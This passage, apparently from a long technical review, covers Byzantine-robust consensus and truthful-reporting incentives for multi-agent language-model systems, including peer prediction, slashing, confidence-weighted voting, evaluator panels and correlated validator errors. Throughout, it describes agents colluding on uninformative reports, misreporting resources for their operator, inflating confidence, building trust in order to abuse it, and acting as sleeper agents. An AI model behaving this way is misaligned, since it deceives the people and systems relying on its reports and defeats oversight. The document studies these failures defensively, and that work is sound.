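But if both agents always report "idle" without looking, their reports always match and each earns 1.00. This is also an equilibrium, since an agent that switched to "busy" would earn nothing. The reports contain no information about the machines, yet the agents earn more than if both reported truthfully. Shnayder and colleagues warn that such a scheme could lead otherwise truthful agents to start misreporting.

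One repair, credited to Dasgupta and Ghosh, uses several machines. An agent earns a point if the two agents' reports on a shared machine match, but loses a point if its report on a second machine matches the other agent's report on a third. The penalty offsets the agreement that would occur by chance. Two agents that always report "idle" match in both comparisons, so they earn zero.

| What both agents do | Points for a match only | Points after the deduction |
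|---|---|---|
| Report what they see | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Always report "idle" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they see | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Report "idle" for even machine numbers and "busy" for odd ones | 1.00 | 0.50 |

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) reaches a similar compromise for forecasts, where uninformative equilibria remain but pay nothing. It is harder to discourage agents from agreeing to swap labels. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, in a large class of mechanisms, some agreed relabelling always pays at least as much as telling the truth.

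The last row shows a more damaging strategy, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown identified in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016). Agents can often coordinate on something that is easy to observe but irrelevant, such as the length of an essay they are supposed to grade. Here, they can base their reports on whether a machine's number is even or odd. If half the numbers are even, reports on different machines match only half the time, so the agents keep 0.50 points, well above the 0.195 for reporting the truth. Gao and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can rule this out if it uses only the agents' reports and doesn't know in advance how their observations are related.

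Their simpler alternative is to have a trusted evaluator check the item with some probability and reward the agent based on agreement with that check. Otherwise, the agent gets a fixed reward. Other agents' reports don't affect the reward, so coordinating with them achieves nothing. This needs fewer checks than a scheme that combines checks with peer prediction, under a condition that all the peer-prediction schemes they examined satisfy. If a trusted monitor inspects one machine in twenty, a lie that gains an agent 2 points lowers its expected reward when being caught would lose it more than 40 points.

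A single reliable participant can play the same role. In *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources* (2019), payments depend on the differences between sensors' reports. If one sensor is known to be honest, the scheme can compare the others with it, and truthful behaviour becomes the only equilibrium.

Peer prediction fits the schedulers poorly because only one agent reads each machine. The other six reports are useful evidence only if the machines' loads rise and fall together. If the loads are independent and 55% of machines are idle, an agent scored on matches does best to report "idle" whatever it sees. Shnayder and colleagues also assume that agents care only about their payments, whereas a scheduler has a stake in the result. In the two-agent example, an agent that sees "idle" raises its chance of a match by about 45 percentage points by reporting truthfully.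 If reporting "busy" were worth 2 points to it, a match would have to earn it at least about 4.4 points to make the truthful report the better choice.

### Deposits and the proof they require

A penalty works only if the designer can collect it. Proof-of-stake blockchains ensure this by requiring each validator, a participant that votes on new blocks, to lock up a deposit in advance. In Ethereum, a validator that signs two different blocks for the same position, or two votes that contradict each other, is slashed, meaning it loses part of its deposit and has to leave. A validator that goes offline loses much smaller amounts, because it may have just crashed.

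Slashing needs no judge, because two conflicting signatures are proof of equivocation that anyone can check. The scheduler that gives all six agents the same false figure of 12 signs one consistent statement, so it leaves no such proof. A deposit could still cover false readings, but the evidence would have to come from an audit, and someone would have to decide how large a discrepancy counts as a lie. Suppose audit errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cores. If an agent forfeits its deposit whenever the gap exceeds 6 cores, an honest agent loses it in about 0.3% of audits, while an agent that hides 4 cores is caught in only about 16%. Lowering the limit would catch more lies but also punish more honest agents.

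Zhang and Liu also discuss staking and slashing, and suggest that departments could pledge future budgets or bonuses. But their model's update rule reduces only a department's trust score, and with it the department's influence on later results. An agent that cares only about the current result therefore loses little when it is penalized.

### Who pays when the participant is an AI agent

A language model owns no money, so its operator pays the fine. This can work economically because the operator profits when the planner leaves its machine alone, and it can change the prompt, choose another model or check reports before they go out. But the operator may not know that its agent misreports until the first fine arrives, and the agent may never learn of the fine.

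Reputation penalties have a similar weakness because they attach to an identity, and an operator can often start a new copy of an agent under a new name. Zhang and Liu's square-root weighting even rewards running several copies, since one agent with a trust score of 4 has a weight of 2, but four agents with a score of 1 each have a combined weight of 4. Software agents are easier to multiply than departments in a company, unless someone controls who may register.

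A penalty can influence the agent itself only through its prompt or its training. An agent can take account of a penalty described in its prompt, and the relay drone studied by Huang and colleagues behaved largely as its stated score rewarded. But the insider-trading teams often deceived their manager even when the prompt required honesty, so a designer cannot assume that a written rule or fine will have the intended effect.

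There is better evidence for training. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) turns peer prediction into a training signal for language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert read is scored by the natural logarithm of the later probability minus that of the earlier one. If its answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, it scores about 0.92. If its answer misleads the expert and the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1, it scores about −0.69.

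Researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring never used the correct answers and the expert used for scoring was about 60 times smaller than the model being trained. This training also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

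The scores can fail when several agents deceive at once. In one set-up with four participants, a single deceptive agent scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or more were deceptive, they scored better. Using a much smaller expert largely avoided this problem, though Qiu and colleagues offer no guarantee against collusion. The relationship between scores and accuracy also varies by subject. Across topics in mathematics, the correlation was 0.80, but in general knowledge it was −0.56, so training on the scores there might reward wrong answers.

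The experiment shows that rewards can change a model's behavior by changing its weights. It does not show that a deployed agent with fixed weights would respond to a fine, or that a model trained on questions with correct answers would report its idle cores truthfully when a lie would benefit its operator.

Developers could test this. If the bias formula describes an agent, doubling the penalty weight should halve its bias. They could tell Huang and colleagues' relay that it will lose points for every false value found in a later check, then vary the number of points and measure how often it still misreports. If the rate did not fall as the penalty increased, the penalty would give the operator a reason to replace the agent but would not make the agent more honest.

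## Weighing agents by the quality of their answers

Fines and deposits work only if someone can later establish what an agent knew. For some questions, the other agents can check an answer at once because they could have worked it out themselves. Suppose the seven schedulers all have the same job list and must say how many machines the batch will need. The right answer is 40. A scheduler that receives "60" from another can redo the calculation, so it need not give that answer a full vote. Several recent designs use such checks to give some language-model agents more influence than others. The designs differ mainly in who judges the answers.

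### Letting the most confident agent win

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose CP-WBFT, short for "confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance". Each agent receives the question and produces an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. Two steps then lead to the group's answer:

1. Each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident.
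2. For each answer, the protocol averages the confidence of the agents that now support it. The highest average wins, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie.

An ordinary weighted vote adds up the confidence behind each answer, but this protocol averages it, so one confident agent can outweigh several less confident ones. Suppose one scheduler answers 40 with confidence 0.95 and six answer 50 with confidence 0.6 each. With addition, 50 would win by 3.6 to 0.95. With averaging, 40 wins by 0.95 to 0.6.

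The confidence comes from one of two probes. The prompt-level probe simply asks the model to state its confidence along with its answer. The hidden-level probe uses numbers that the model computes internally while it writes. For every token of the answer, a layer partway through the model produces a list of typically 4,096 numbers. The probe averages these lists over the whole answer, compresses the result to a list h of 256 numbers, and calculates

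C = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Zheng and colleagues fitted the weights w and the constant b to answers already marked right or wrong. On mathematics answers that the probe had not seen, it told right from wrong about 85% of the time.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng and colleagues tested groups with one honest agent and either six or 14 agents they call Byzantine, which ran a weaker model. In the tests of stated confidence, the honest agent ran GPT-4o mini and the others ran GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the tests of the hidden-level probe, the honest agent ran Llama 3.1 and the others ran Llama 3, both with 8 billion parameters. Each task had ten questions, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. The safety questions test, for example, whether a model will explain how to kill someone in a video game, a harmless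 request that sounds dangerous. The table covers groups in which every agent communicates with every other.

| Task | Probe | Byzantine agents | Agents right at the start | Group's answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 6 of 7 | 70.0% | 90% |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 14 of 15 | 52.7% | 80% |
| Mathematics | Hidden-level | 6 of 7 | 14.3% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Hidden-level | 14 of 15 | 6.7% | 100% |
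| Safety | Stated confidence | 6 of 7 | 25.7% | 30% |
| Safety | Stated confidence | 14 of 15 | 19.3% | 40% |
| Safety | Hidden-level | 6 of 7 | 14.3% | 100% |
| Safety | Hidden-level | 14 of 15 | 6.7% | 100% |

The 90% in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a simple majority vote might have done well too. If 70% of the agents started with the right answer, the six weaker ones must have been right at least 65% of the time. On the safety questions, where the weaker agents were usually wrong, relying on stated confidence gave the right answer only three times in ten. The prompt for those questions asked agents how sure they were that they should answer, rather than how sure they were of being right.

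The hidden-level probe succeeded on all ten questions, but each question probably tested it on only one comparison. The weaker agents all ran the same model with the same settings, so they are likely to have given the same wrong answer with about the same score. In a larger test, the mathematics probe for Llama 3.1 would rank a random right answer above a random wrong one about 92% of the time. At that rate, a probe would rank ten pairs in a row correctly about 43% of the time, so ten successes are compatible with a probe that makes a fair number of errors.

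The shape of the network determined how far the right answer spread. Besides fully connected groups, Zheng and colleagues tested stars, trees, chains, layers and random networks. With the hidden-level probe and seven agents, all seven ended with the right answer in a star with the stronger agent at the centre, compared with three in a chain and two in a star with a weaker agent at the centre. The group's answer was still right in every case because the second step uses every agent's confidence. No agent in a chain can see all of those confidence values, so someone has to collect them.

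Classical theory allows at most two Byzantine agents among seven, and Zheng and colleagues present their results as exceeding that bound. The results do not contradict it, because the bound is for the worst possible adversaries, and the weaker models were not trying to defeat the group. They followed the rules, told everyone the same thing and reported their confidence sincerely, so their errors were epistemic faults. The results also measure a different kind of success. Classical agreement requires only that the non-faulty participants agree with each other, which is trivially true when there is only one. The group reached a correct answer, which classical consensus does not guarantee.

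### One liar is enough

Averaging lets one confident agent overrule six others, whether it is well informed or lying. If six schedulers answer 40 with confidence 0.95 and the seventh answers 60 with confidence 1.0, all six adopt 60 in the first step. CP-WBFT therefore cannot guarantee a correct answer against even one dishonest agent when it uses stated confidence. Summing confidence instead would limit a liar to roughly one vote, but six mistaken agents would then usually outvote the one that is right, removing most of the advantage over ordinary voting.

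Lee and colleagues raised this objection and tested it in the experiments described earlier, where they attacked CP-WBFT with an adversary that always claimed full confidence. The damage was worse on harder questions. With one adversary among seven fully connected agents, the accuracy of the stronger honest agents fell from 68% to 47% on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, and from 78% to zero on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. In another test, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem from the 2025 HMMT competition on their own, but 10% after exchanging answers with three adversaries.

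The hidden-level probe is harder to manipulate through text, since an agent cannot raise its score by writing "1.0". But the probe runs on the sender's machine, and the machine's owner can change the number before sending it. To rule this out, trusted hardware would have to prove that the reading came from the stated model while it wrote that particular answer. Even a genuine reading might mislead, because the probe was trained on sincere mistakes. None of Zheng and colleagues' agents were instructed to lie, so their results do not show what score a deliberately false answer would get.

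### Separate workers and evaluators

An agent has less opportunity to inflate its own score if other agents award it. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) describe DecentLLMs, a leaderless system in which worker agents answer questions and evaluator agents score the answers. They argue that a group with a leader wastes a round whenever the leader is Byzantine, and may accept a mediocre answer from an honest leader even when another agent has a better one.

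1. The user sends a question to all the workers, and each answers without consulting the others.
2. The workers send their answers to all the evaluators through a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation.
3. Each evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts and whether its logic holds.
4. The evaluators exchange their scores in the same way and combine them into one score out of 100 for each answer.
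5. The highest-scoring answer wins, and each evaluator sends it to the user.

The system assumes a known limit on message delays and requires slightly more than a bare honest majority in both groups. With N evaluators, the number that are Byzantine must be below (N − 1)/2, rounded down, so a group of 15 can include at most six.

The evaluators combine their scores with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the given points. With one criterion, it is the ordinary median. With several, each evaluator in effect pulls the result towards its own scores with the same strength, regardless of distance.

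Suppose five evaluators score an answer on two criteria. Four are honest and give it (12, 18), (18, 12), (18, 18) and (15, 15), while the fifth maliciously gives it (0, 0). At the point (15, 15), the pull towards (0, 0) cancels the pull towards (18, 18), and the pulls towards (12, 18) and (18, 12) cancel each other. The geometric median is therefore (15, 15), a total of 30, whereas the mean is (12.6, 12.6), a total of 25.2. If the scale allowed negative scores and the fifth evaluator gave (−1000, −1000), the geometric median would not move, because the direction of the pull would be the same.

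### When honest evaluators disagree

If the evaluator that gave (18, 18) also turns malicious and gives (0, 0), the three remaining honest evaluators all award a total of 30 but disagree about which criterion is weaker. They therefore pull the geometric median in slightly different directions, which partly cancel, while the two malicious evaluators pull it in exactly the same direction. It moves to about (13.3, 13.3), a total of 26.5, which is lower than any honest evaluator's total. The ordinary median of the five totals would still be 30.

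This probably explains a failure that Jo and Park observed. They took eight honest evaluators and added up to seven Byzantine ones, which gave full marks to a Byzantine worker and zero to everyone else. The honest workers' answers won with up to six Byzantine evaluators. With seven, the Byzantine worker won, although eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. Judging by the published scores, the ordinary median of the totals would still have picked an honest worker. The eight honest evaluators each gave the best worker at least 66 points and the Byzantine worker at most 39, so seven Byzantine evaluators could not have pushed the best worker's median below 66 or the Byzantine worker's above 39.

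The honest scores varied greatly, from 19 to 100 points for one correct answer, and a wrong answer finished ahead of two correct ones. Jo and Park acknowledge that the scoring needs to be more reliable, and Lee and colleagues criticise DecentLLMs for being brittle when scores vary widely. The Byzantine worker in the test was also easy to recognise because it inserted advertisements and altered numbers at random.

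On 100 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's answer and 50 for a majority vote, but they did not run those votes. They assumed that the leader always proposed the worst answer that could still pass, so the typical gap is probably smaller. Many of the evaluators, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, were also much stronger than the workers, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. A fairer test would also compare DecentLLMs with having the evaluators answer the questions themselves.

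### Scoring the answers one receives

In Lee and colleagues' Self-Anchored Consensus, the filter for unordered answers described earlier, agents do not share their scores with each other. The scoring prompt includes an instruction to solve the problem independently before judging the proposed answer.

Suppose f = 3 and a scheduler scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Of the four answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest three and keeps the one at 0.7. It then reads the remaining answers from highest score to lowest, and is instructed to prefer those with high scores but to keep its own if it still believes it is correct. After six such rounds, each agent has a final answer. These answers may differ, so a group that needs a single decision still has to vote on them.

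The method requires an (f + 1)-robust network, where f includes both weak and hostile agents. Lee and colleagues therefore set f to 3 for groups with two weak agents and one adversary. Seven agents that all hear one another form a 4-robust network, the minimum required when f is 3. Lee and colleagues prove that after every agent discards up to f neighbours, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others.

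But that agent could be the liar. Three fully connected agents with f = 1 satisfy the condition, yet if the two honest agents misjudge each other's answers and discard them, both listen only to the liar. The condition is therefore enough only if the agents score each other's answers accurately. To guarantee a path for honest information even when agents discard the wrong neighbours, the network would have to be (2f + 1)-robust, the same condition as for filters on numbers.

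In the tests where CP-WBFT collapsed, Self-Anchored Consensus did much better. These are the accuracies of the honest agents before and after the discussion in fully connected groups:

| Questions | Adversaries | Stronger agents | Weaker agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 68% → 72% | 42% → 55% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 74% → 67% | 67% → 72% |
| HMMT 2025 | 3 | 100% → 93% | none |

The gains on MATH-500 suggest that agents can sometimes recognise a right answer that they did not find themselves. In the two competitions, the stronger agents would have done better answering alone. Discussion among seven agents over six rounds also takes 7 · (1 + 2 · 6) = 91 model calls per question, compared with about seven for CP-WBFT with stated confidence.

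Like the tests of CP-WBFT, the last row has more adversaries than the classical bound allows, with three among seven agents. Here too, the adversaries were far from the worst possible. They replayed a weak model's answers to unrelated questions, and a competent agent can usually reject such answers. An adversary that gave a plausible wrong answer with a persuasive derivation would be a harder test.

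Lee and colleagues' objection to trusting reported confidence leaves open whether an agent's own judgment is more trustworthy. They say the main danger is that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. *one axis no brake*, a paper on debate among language models, argues that filtering out harmful suggestions is a form of self-knowledge, and that it fails on the hard questions where a group needs it most. The paper recommends adding outside information, for example from an external verifier or retrieved evidence.

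### Earning a larger vote

A group can also judge agents by their record. In the weighted voting scheme of Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network*, the model that receives a user's question becomes the leader and sends its answer to the others. Each of them writes its own answer and votes for the leader's unless it thinks its own is better. The leader's answer passes if the votes for it, including the leader's own, carry more than two thirds of the total weight. A second round of votes confirms the result. The weight of agent j is

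Wⱼ = α · Aⱼ + β · Bⱼ, with α + β = 1,

where Aⱼ is the agent's share of the group's quality scores and Bⱼ its share of the trust scores. At the start of each round, the leader can update both according to how the agents performed in the last one.

Fifteen volunteers rated ten models to set the first quality weights. Qwen 2.5 averaged 88.7 points out of 100 and received a weight of 0.206, while SparkDesk 4.0 averaged 77.6 and received 0.027. An 11-point difference in ratings thus became a nearly eightfold difference in voting power.

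Such weights change how many faults the group can tolerate. With equal votes, ten agents can tolerate three Byzantine ones. If quality alone set the weights, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o would together hold 38% of the vote. Those two could block every decision, or make up the whole overlap between two conflicting quorums. Luo and colleagues prove their scheme safe for f Byzantine agents among 3f + 1, but because the protocol weights votes, safety depends instead on Byzantine agents holding less than a third of the total weight.

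The simulations provide little evidence that the weights identify trustworthy agents. Luo and colleagues drew the trust scores at random from a normal distribution, so the scores don't reflect how well any agent performed. They also measure security as the probability that a proposal passes, which counts a bad answer as a success if it gets enough votes.

The objection to self-reported confidence also applies here, but less strongly. A dishonest follower can claim that its own answer is better than the leader's, but its weight limits the damage. A dishonest leader is more dangerous, because it could give its allies more weight unless the followers can recalculate the weights themselves. Lee and colleagues consider leaders open to manipulation for broadly the same reason that reported confidence is.

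### How much a little trust is worth

Reducing an agent's weight does not always reduce its influence in proportion. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe discussions among language models with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for human groups. Leaving out a term for how much of its current belief an agent retains, each agent updates its belief as follows:

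new belief = γ · (initial belief) + (1 − γ) · (trust-weighted average of the neighbours' beliefs).

The stubbornness γ is 0 for an agent that only follows others and 1 for one that never changes its answer. Suppose six honest schedulers start out certain that the answer is 40, while a seventh always insists on 60. If the honest schedulers have γ = 0.1 and trust all six neighbours equally, they end up giving 60 a probability of 60%. If they cut the seventh agent's share of their trust from a sixth to a fiftieth, that probability falls to about 15%. But if γ is 0, they all end up certain of 60 as long as they give the seventh agent any trust at all.

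Abedini and colleagues found that the model closely fits the behaviour of several families of language models, and that one stubborn and persuasive agent can take over a group. Making the honest agents more stubborn protects them but also makes it harder for them to agree. The researchers therefore propose adjusting trust during the discussion, and report that this limits an adversary's influence while the group continues to cooperate.

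### Building trust in order to abuse it

An agent that knows its behaviour is being recorded can behave well until its vote carries enough weight. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) calls this "trust camouflage". It argues that its own system copes because one check evaluates every message and another records each agent's violations, so an agent is exposed once it starts to misbehave. But the record changes only after the first check recognises a harmful message. If the first lie is plausible and the decision cannot be reversed, lowering trust in the agent afterwards comes too late.

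*DynaTrust* (2026) addresses sleeper agents, which behave normally until something triggers them. It uses Bayesian reasoning to update each agent's trust score gradually, and weights votes by both trust and confidence. Gradual updates keep one mistake from ruining an honest agent's standing, but they can also slow the response to an agent that has just turned hostile. If agents report their own confidence, a trusted sleeper could also exaggerate its confidence to give its vote more weight.

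Selective lying is harder to detect than a sudden change. Suppose a scheduler takes part in 100 decisions, lies in the two that affect its own machine and is right in the other 98. It is right more often than an honest agent with 90% accuracy, so a rule that weights agents by overall accuracy gives the liar more influence. Keeping a separate record for each kind of decision would help, because the scheduler was wrong both times its own machine was at stake. But two cases are not much evidence, since an honest agent might get both wrong by chance.

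### What each design leaves to trust

| Design | Who judges the answers | What still has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT with stated confidence | The agent that gave the answer | Every agent states its confidence sincerely, and the more confident agent is usually right |
| CP-WBFT with the hidden-level probe | A probe on that agent's machine | The owner leaves the probe and its readings alone, and it ranks right answers above wrong ones |
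| DecentLLMs | Separate evaluators | Slightly more than a bare majority are honest, and their scores are accurate and broadly consistent |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | Each agent that receives an answer | Honest agents can tell good answers from bad ones, including their own |
| Luo and colleagues' weighted voting | The leader, using past performance | The leader sets the weights fairly, Byzantine agents hold less than a third of the weight, and past behaviour predicts the next vote |

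For questions with a checkable answer, it is safer to have the receiving agents or a separate panel score the answers, because a single liar then cannot decide the outcome just by claiming to be certain. Neither method helps much if the judges all make the same mistake, as models from one family may do.

If a scheduler reads 28 idle cores and reports 12, none of the judges can detect the false report, because they have no calculation to repeat. The agent's stated confidence doesn't help either, since it can be certain of its reading and still report another number. Only the agent's record could help, and only if it contains outside evidence of earlier readings, as the audits of Zhang and Liu do.

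## Agents that follow the protocol and are wrong

A quorum rule protects a group as long as no more than f members misbehave. In He and Yu's example, none of the AI validators misbehaves, yet they give a service account write access to a production system. They all receive the same request, system snapshot, policy and evidence, and enough of them approve the change for it to pass, even though it breaks the system's own isolation rule.

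A certificate, as He and Yu define it, is a set of signed approvals that reaches the quorum. A system has the Honest Quorum Problem if validators that follow the protocol can, on their own, produce a certificate for a change that breaks the application's rules. A change that satisfies the rules may still be unsafe, because the rules may be incomplete. For example, if they forbid crossing the isolation boundary but don't mention disk space, a change that takes the service down by filling the disk is valid.

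### Errors that coincide and errors that scatter

A validator that follows the protocol commits an epistemic fault when it approves a bad change, rejects a good one, abstains when the group needs its vote, or classifies the change differently from the others on the same evidence. The harm depends on what the other validators do.

Suppose ten validators vote on a change and six approvals are enough to pass it. If six validators overlook the same problem, the bad change goes through. These errors, which He and Yu call coherent, threaten safety. If only two validators overlook the problem and the rest reject the change or abstain, the mistakes do no damage. Errors that don't support the same bad result are dispersive. They mainly threaten liveness, because a harmless change can fall short of six approvals when some validators time out, others misread the policy and others confuse two accounts.

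### Three conditions on the quorum

He and Yu's model, epistemic Byzantine fault tolerance, keeps the usual limit of f Byzantine validators and adds two limits on validators that follow the protocol. At most e of them wrongly approve the same bad change, and at most u of them have votes that are unusable when a change is good. Both limits are statistical. For example, a designer might choose e so that the true number has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it.

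The quorum q then has to satisfy three conditions:

- **A bad change must fail.** All f Byzantine validators may approve it, along with e mistaken ones, so q > f + e.
- **Two conflicting changes must not both pass.** Two quorums share at least 2q − n validators, and at least one of those must be non-Byzantine, so 2q − n > f. Mistaken validators don't count here because they never sign two conflicting votes.
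- **A good change must be able to pass.** The Byzantine validators may withhold their votes and u others may be unusable, so q ≤ n − f − u.

If e and u are both zero and n = 3f + 1, only the classical quorum of 2f + 1 is left. For ten validators with f = 1 and u = 2, the possible quorums depend on e as follows:

| e | Needed to stop a bad change | Needed to prevent conflicts | Votes a good change can count on | Quorums that work |
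|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 | None |

A value of e = 6 is plausible if most of the validators run the same model. The group would then have to require eight approvals to keep out a bad change, but only seven are guaranteed for a good one.

Adding an eleventh validator solves this only if it doesn't share the others' error. In that case e stays at 6, a good change can count on eight votes, and a quorum of eight works. If the eleventh validator is another copy of the same model, e rises to 7 and the group needs nine approvals, but a good change can still count on only eight. Each further copy raises both the approvals needed and the votes available by one, so a good change remains one vote short.

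Replacing copies with different models can fail too. He and Yu note that more varied validators may lack the tools or expertise to return usable votes. If the replacements cut e from 6 to 3 but raise u from 2 to 4, the group needs six approvals to prevent conflicts and can count on only five.

Some unusable votes have little to do with judgment. In one of He and Yu's examples, two models write the same storage permission with its fields in different orders. A system that compares the raw text treats these as two proposals and splits the votes between them. Sorting the fields before comparing the text fixes this. But if validators interpret a wildcard in the permission differently, merging their votes would hide a real disagreement about what the account may access.

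### Why more copies do not help

Suppose a committee has enough copies of one model to reach the quorum by themselves, and the copies all approve the same 2% of bad changes. At least 2% of bad changes then get through, however many copies the designer adds. He and Yu state the lower bound that the chance of certifying a bad change is at least the chance of the common error. The only way to avoid this is to require more approvals than the copies can supply, but then every good change also needs approval from the remaining validators.

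Partial overlap between errors has a similar effect. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, propose a language for describing how people and AI agents share software development. They calculate the chance that all K reviewers miss a defect as

p^K + ρ(p − p^K),

where p is the chance that one reviewer misses it, and ρ runs from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers that always err together. This is the same as assuming that the reviewers act as one a fraction ρ of the time and independently the rest of the time. With p = 20%, the formula gives:

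| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 20% |

Going from three reviewers to five cuts the risk by a factor of 25 if they are independent, but only by about a quarter if ρ is 0.1. Adding more reviewers cannot bring the risk below ρp, which is 2% here. Simulations by Prifti and colleagues match the formula, but this only confirms that their software implements it. The simulations do not test whether real models err together in this way.

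A single correlation figure can also mislead. He and Yu point out that two committees can have the same error rates and the same correlation between every pair of validators, yet differ greatly in how often many validators fail at once. For example, consider two committees of three validators that must approve changes unanimously. When a change is bad, either none or exactly two of the first committee's validators are wrong, and the four possible cases are equally likely. In the second committee, either all three are wrong or exactly one is, again with four equally likely cases. In both committees, each validator is wrong about half of the bad changes and any two are wrong together about a quarter of them, as if they were independent. But the first committee never approves a bad change, while the second approves 25% of them.

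### Why votes alone cannot show that a change is valid

Suppose all ten validators approve the request to extend the service account's rights. The isolation boundary may be where their evidence places it, or someone may have moved it last week without the evidence showing the change. The request, signatures and votes are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only these cannot tell the cases apart. The schedulers likewise could not tell a false report of 12 idle cores from a true one, but here every validator is sincere.

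He and Yu conclude that guaranteeing validity requires something besides votes. This could be a program or trusted verifier that checks the rule directly, or independent evidence that rules out the bad version. For the service account, a program could list everything the account would be able to reach and compare the list with the current boundary. If such a check covers the whole rule, the vote adds little. AI validators are more useful when the rule depends on context or is impractical to check exactly.

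The remaining option is a measured bound on shared error, e. It limits how often an invalid change is accepted but doesn't show whether a particular change is valid.

### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that their bugs will differ. Knight and Leveson tested this and found that separately written versions can still fail on the same inputs.

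He and Yu cite similar findings for language models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling for the truth may do no better than taking a single answer and can amplify misconceptions the models share. Turkmen and colleagues found that when errors are correlated, the benefit of majority voting levels off sooner than it would if they were independent. Code Triangle, a study of generated code, found clustered errors, which mixing models reduced but did not eliminate.

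These results make it unsafe to assume independence, but they don't give a value for e. The value depends on which validators sit on a committee and which changes they review. For example, two models may share a misconception about history but make different mistakes about access permissions.

### Conformity in large groups

Validators can also make the same mistakes because they see one another's votes. In a 2026 paper in *Science Advances*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied how strongly language models follow a majority. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers built groups of agents from ten Claude, GPT and Llama models and gave each agent one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw the other agents' choices and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing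 and no instruction to follow the majority.

Most models tended to adopt the more popular option. According to PsyPost's *artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, each agent updated its choice ten times on average. Groups running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo kept fluctuating around an even split.

The researchers describe this behaviour with an equation from the physics of magnets, in which many atoms tend to align with one another. In the textbook version, an agent picks option A with probability

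½(1 + tanh(βm)),

where m is A's share of the group minus B's share, and β measures the pull of the majority, which the researchers call the majority force. Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold A, so m = 0.2. If β = 2, the next agent picks A with a probability of 69%, and the majority tends to grow. If β = 0.5, the probability is only 55%, and the majority tends to shrink back towards an even split. The change happens at β = 1.

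The majority force weakens as groups grow, according to the University of Konstanz press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, on AlphaGalileo. This limits how large a group can be and still agree. Öz puts the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

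All of these models are at least two years old, and the more capable ones generally reached agreement in larger groups, so the limits for current models may well be higher. But neither option in the experiment was right or wrong, so it measured conformity without testing whether an agent would give up a correct judgment to join a wrong majority.

A follow-up paper, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), bears more directly on that danger. According to AlphaGalileo's summary, it found that agents that are well aligned individually can agree completely on a wrong decision.

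Conformity could make a committee's validators err together when they would otherwise err separately. Suppose the first four of ten validators to vote all approve a bad change. If the other six see those votes and follow them, e rises from 4 to 10. He and Yu's protocol sends each validator a separate package to judge, so validators can't copy one another's votes, but they can still make the same mistake because of similar training.

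Readiness to follow others helped GPT-5.6 Sol in the red-or-blue game, but it is harmful when a vote is meant to collect separate judgments.

### A panel with different models and roles

He and Yu had earlier designed a review panel meant to make shared errors less likely. In an example from *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, an agent investigating a database connection timeout wrongly concludes that a firewall is blocking traffic and proposes opening the database to the whole internet. Ordinary access checks allow the command because it is correctly formed and the agent has permission to change the firewall.

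The proposed system adds a review before anything happens:

1. The agent submits the exact change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a signed record of what it observed and which tools it used.
2. The control system selects validators from different model families and gives them different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each can read the relevant system data but cannot change anything.
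3. Each validator signs a vote for or against the change. The control system weights the vote by the validator's record in that field and by a certainty score based on past reliability, not on the model's own stated confidence.
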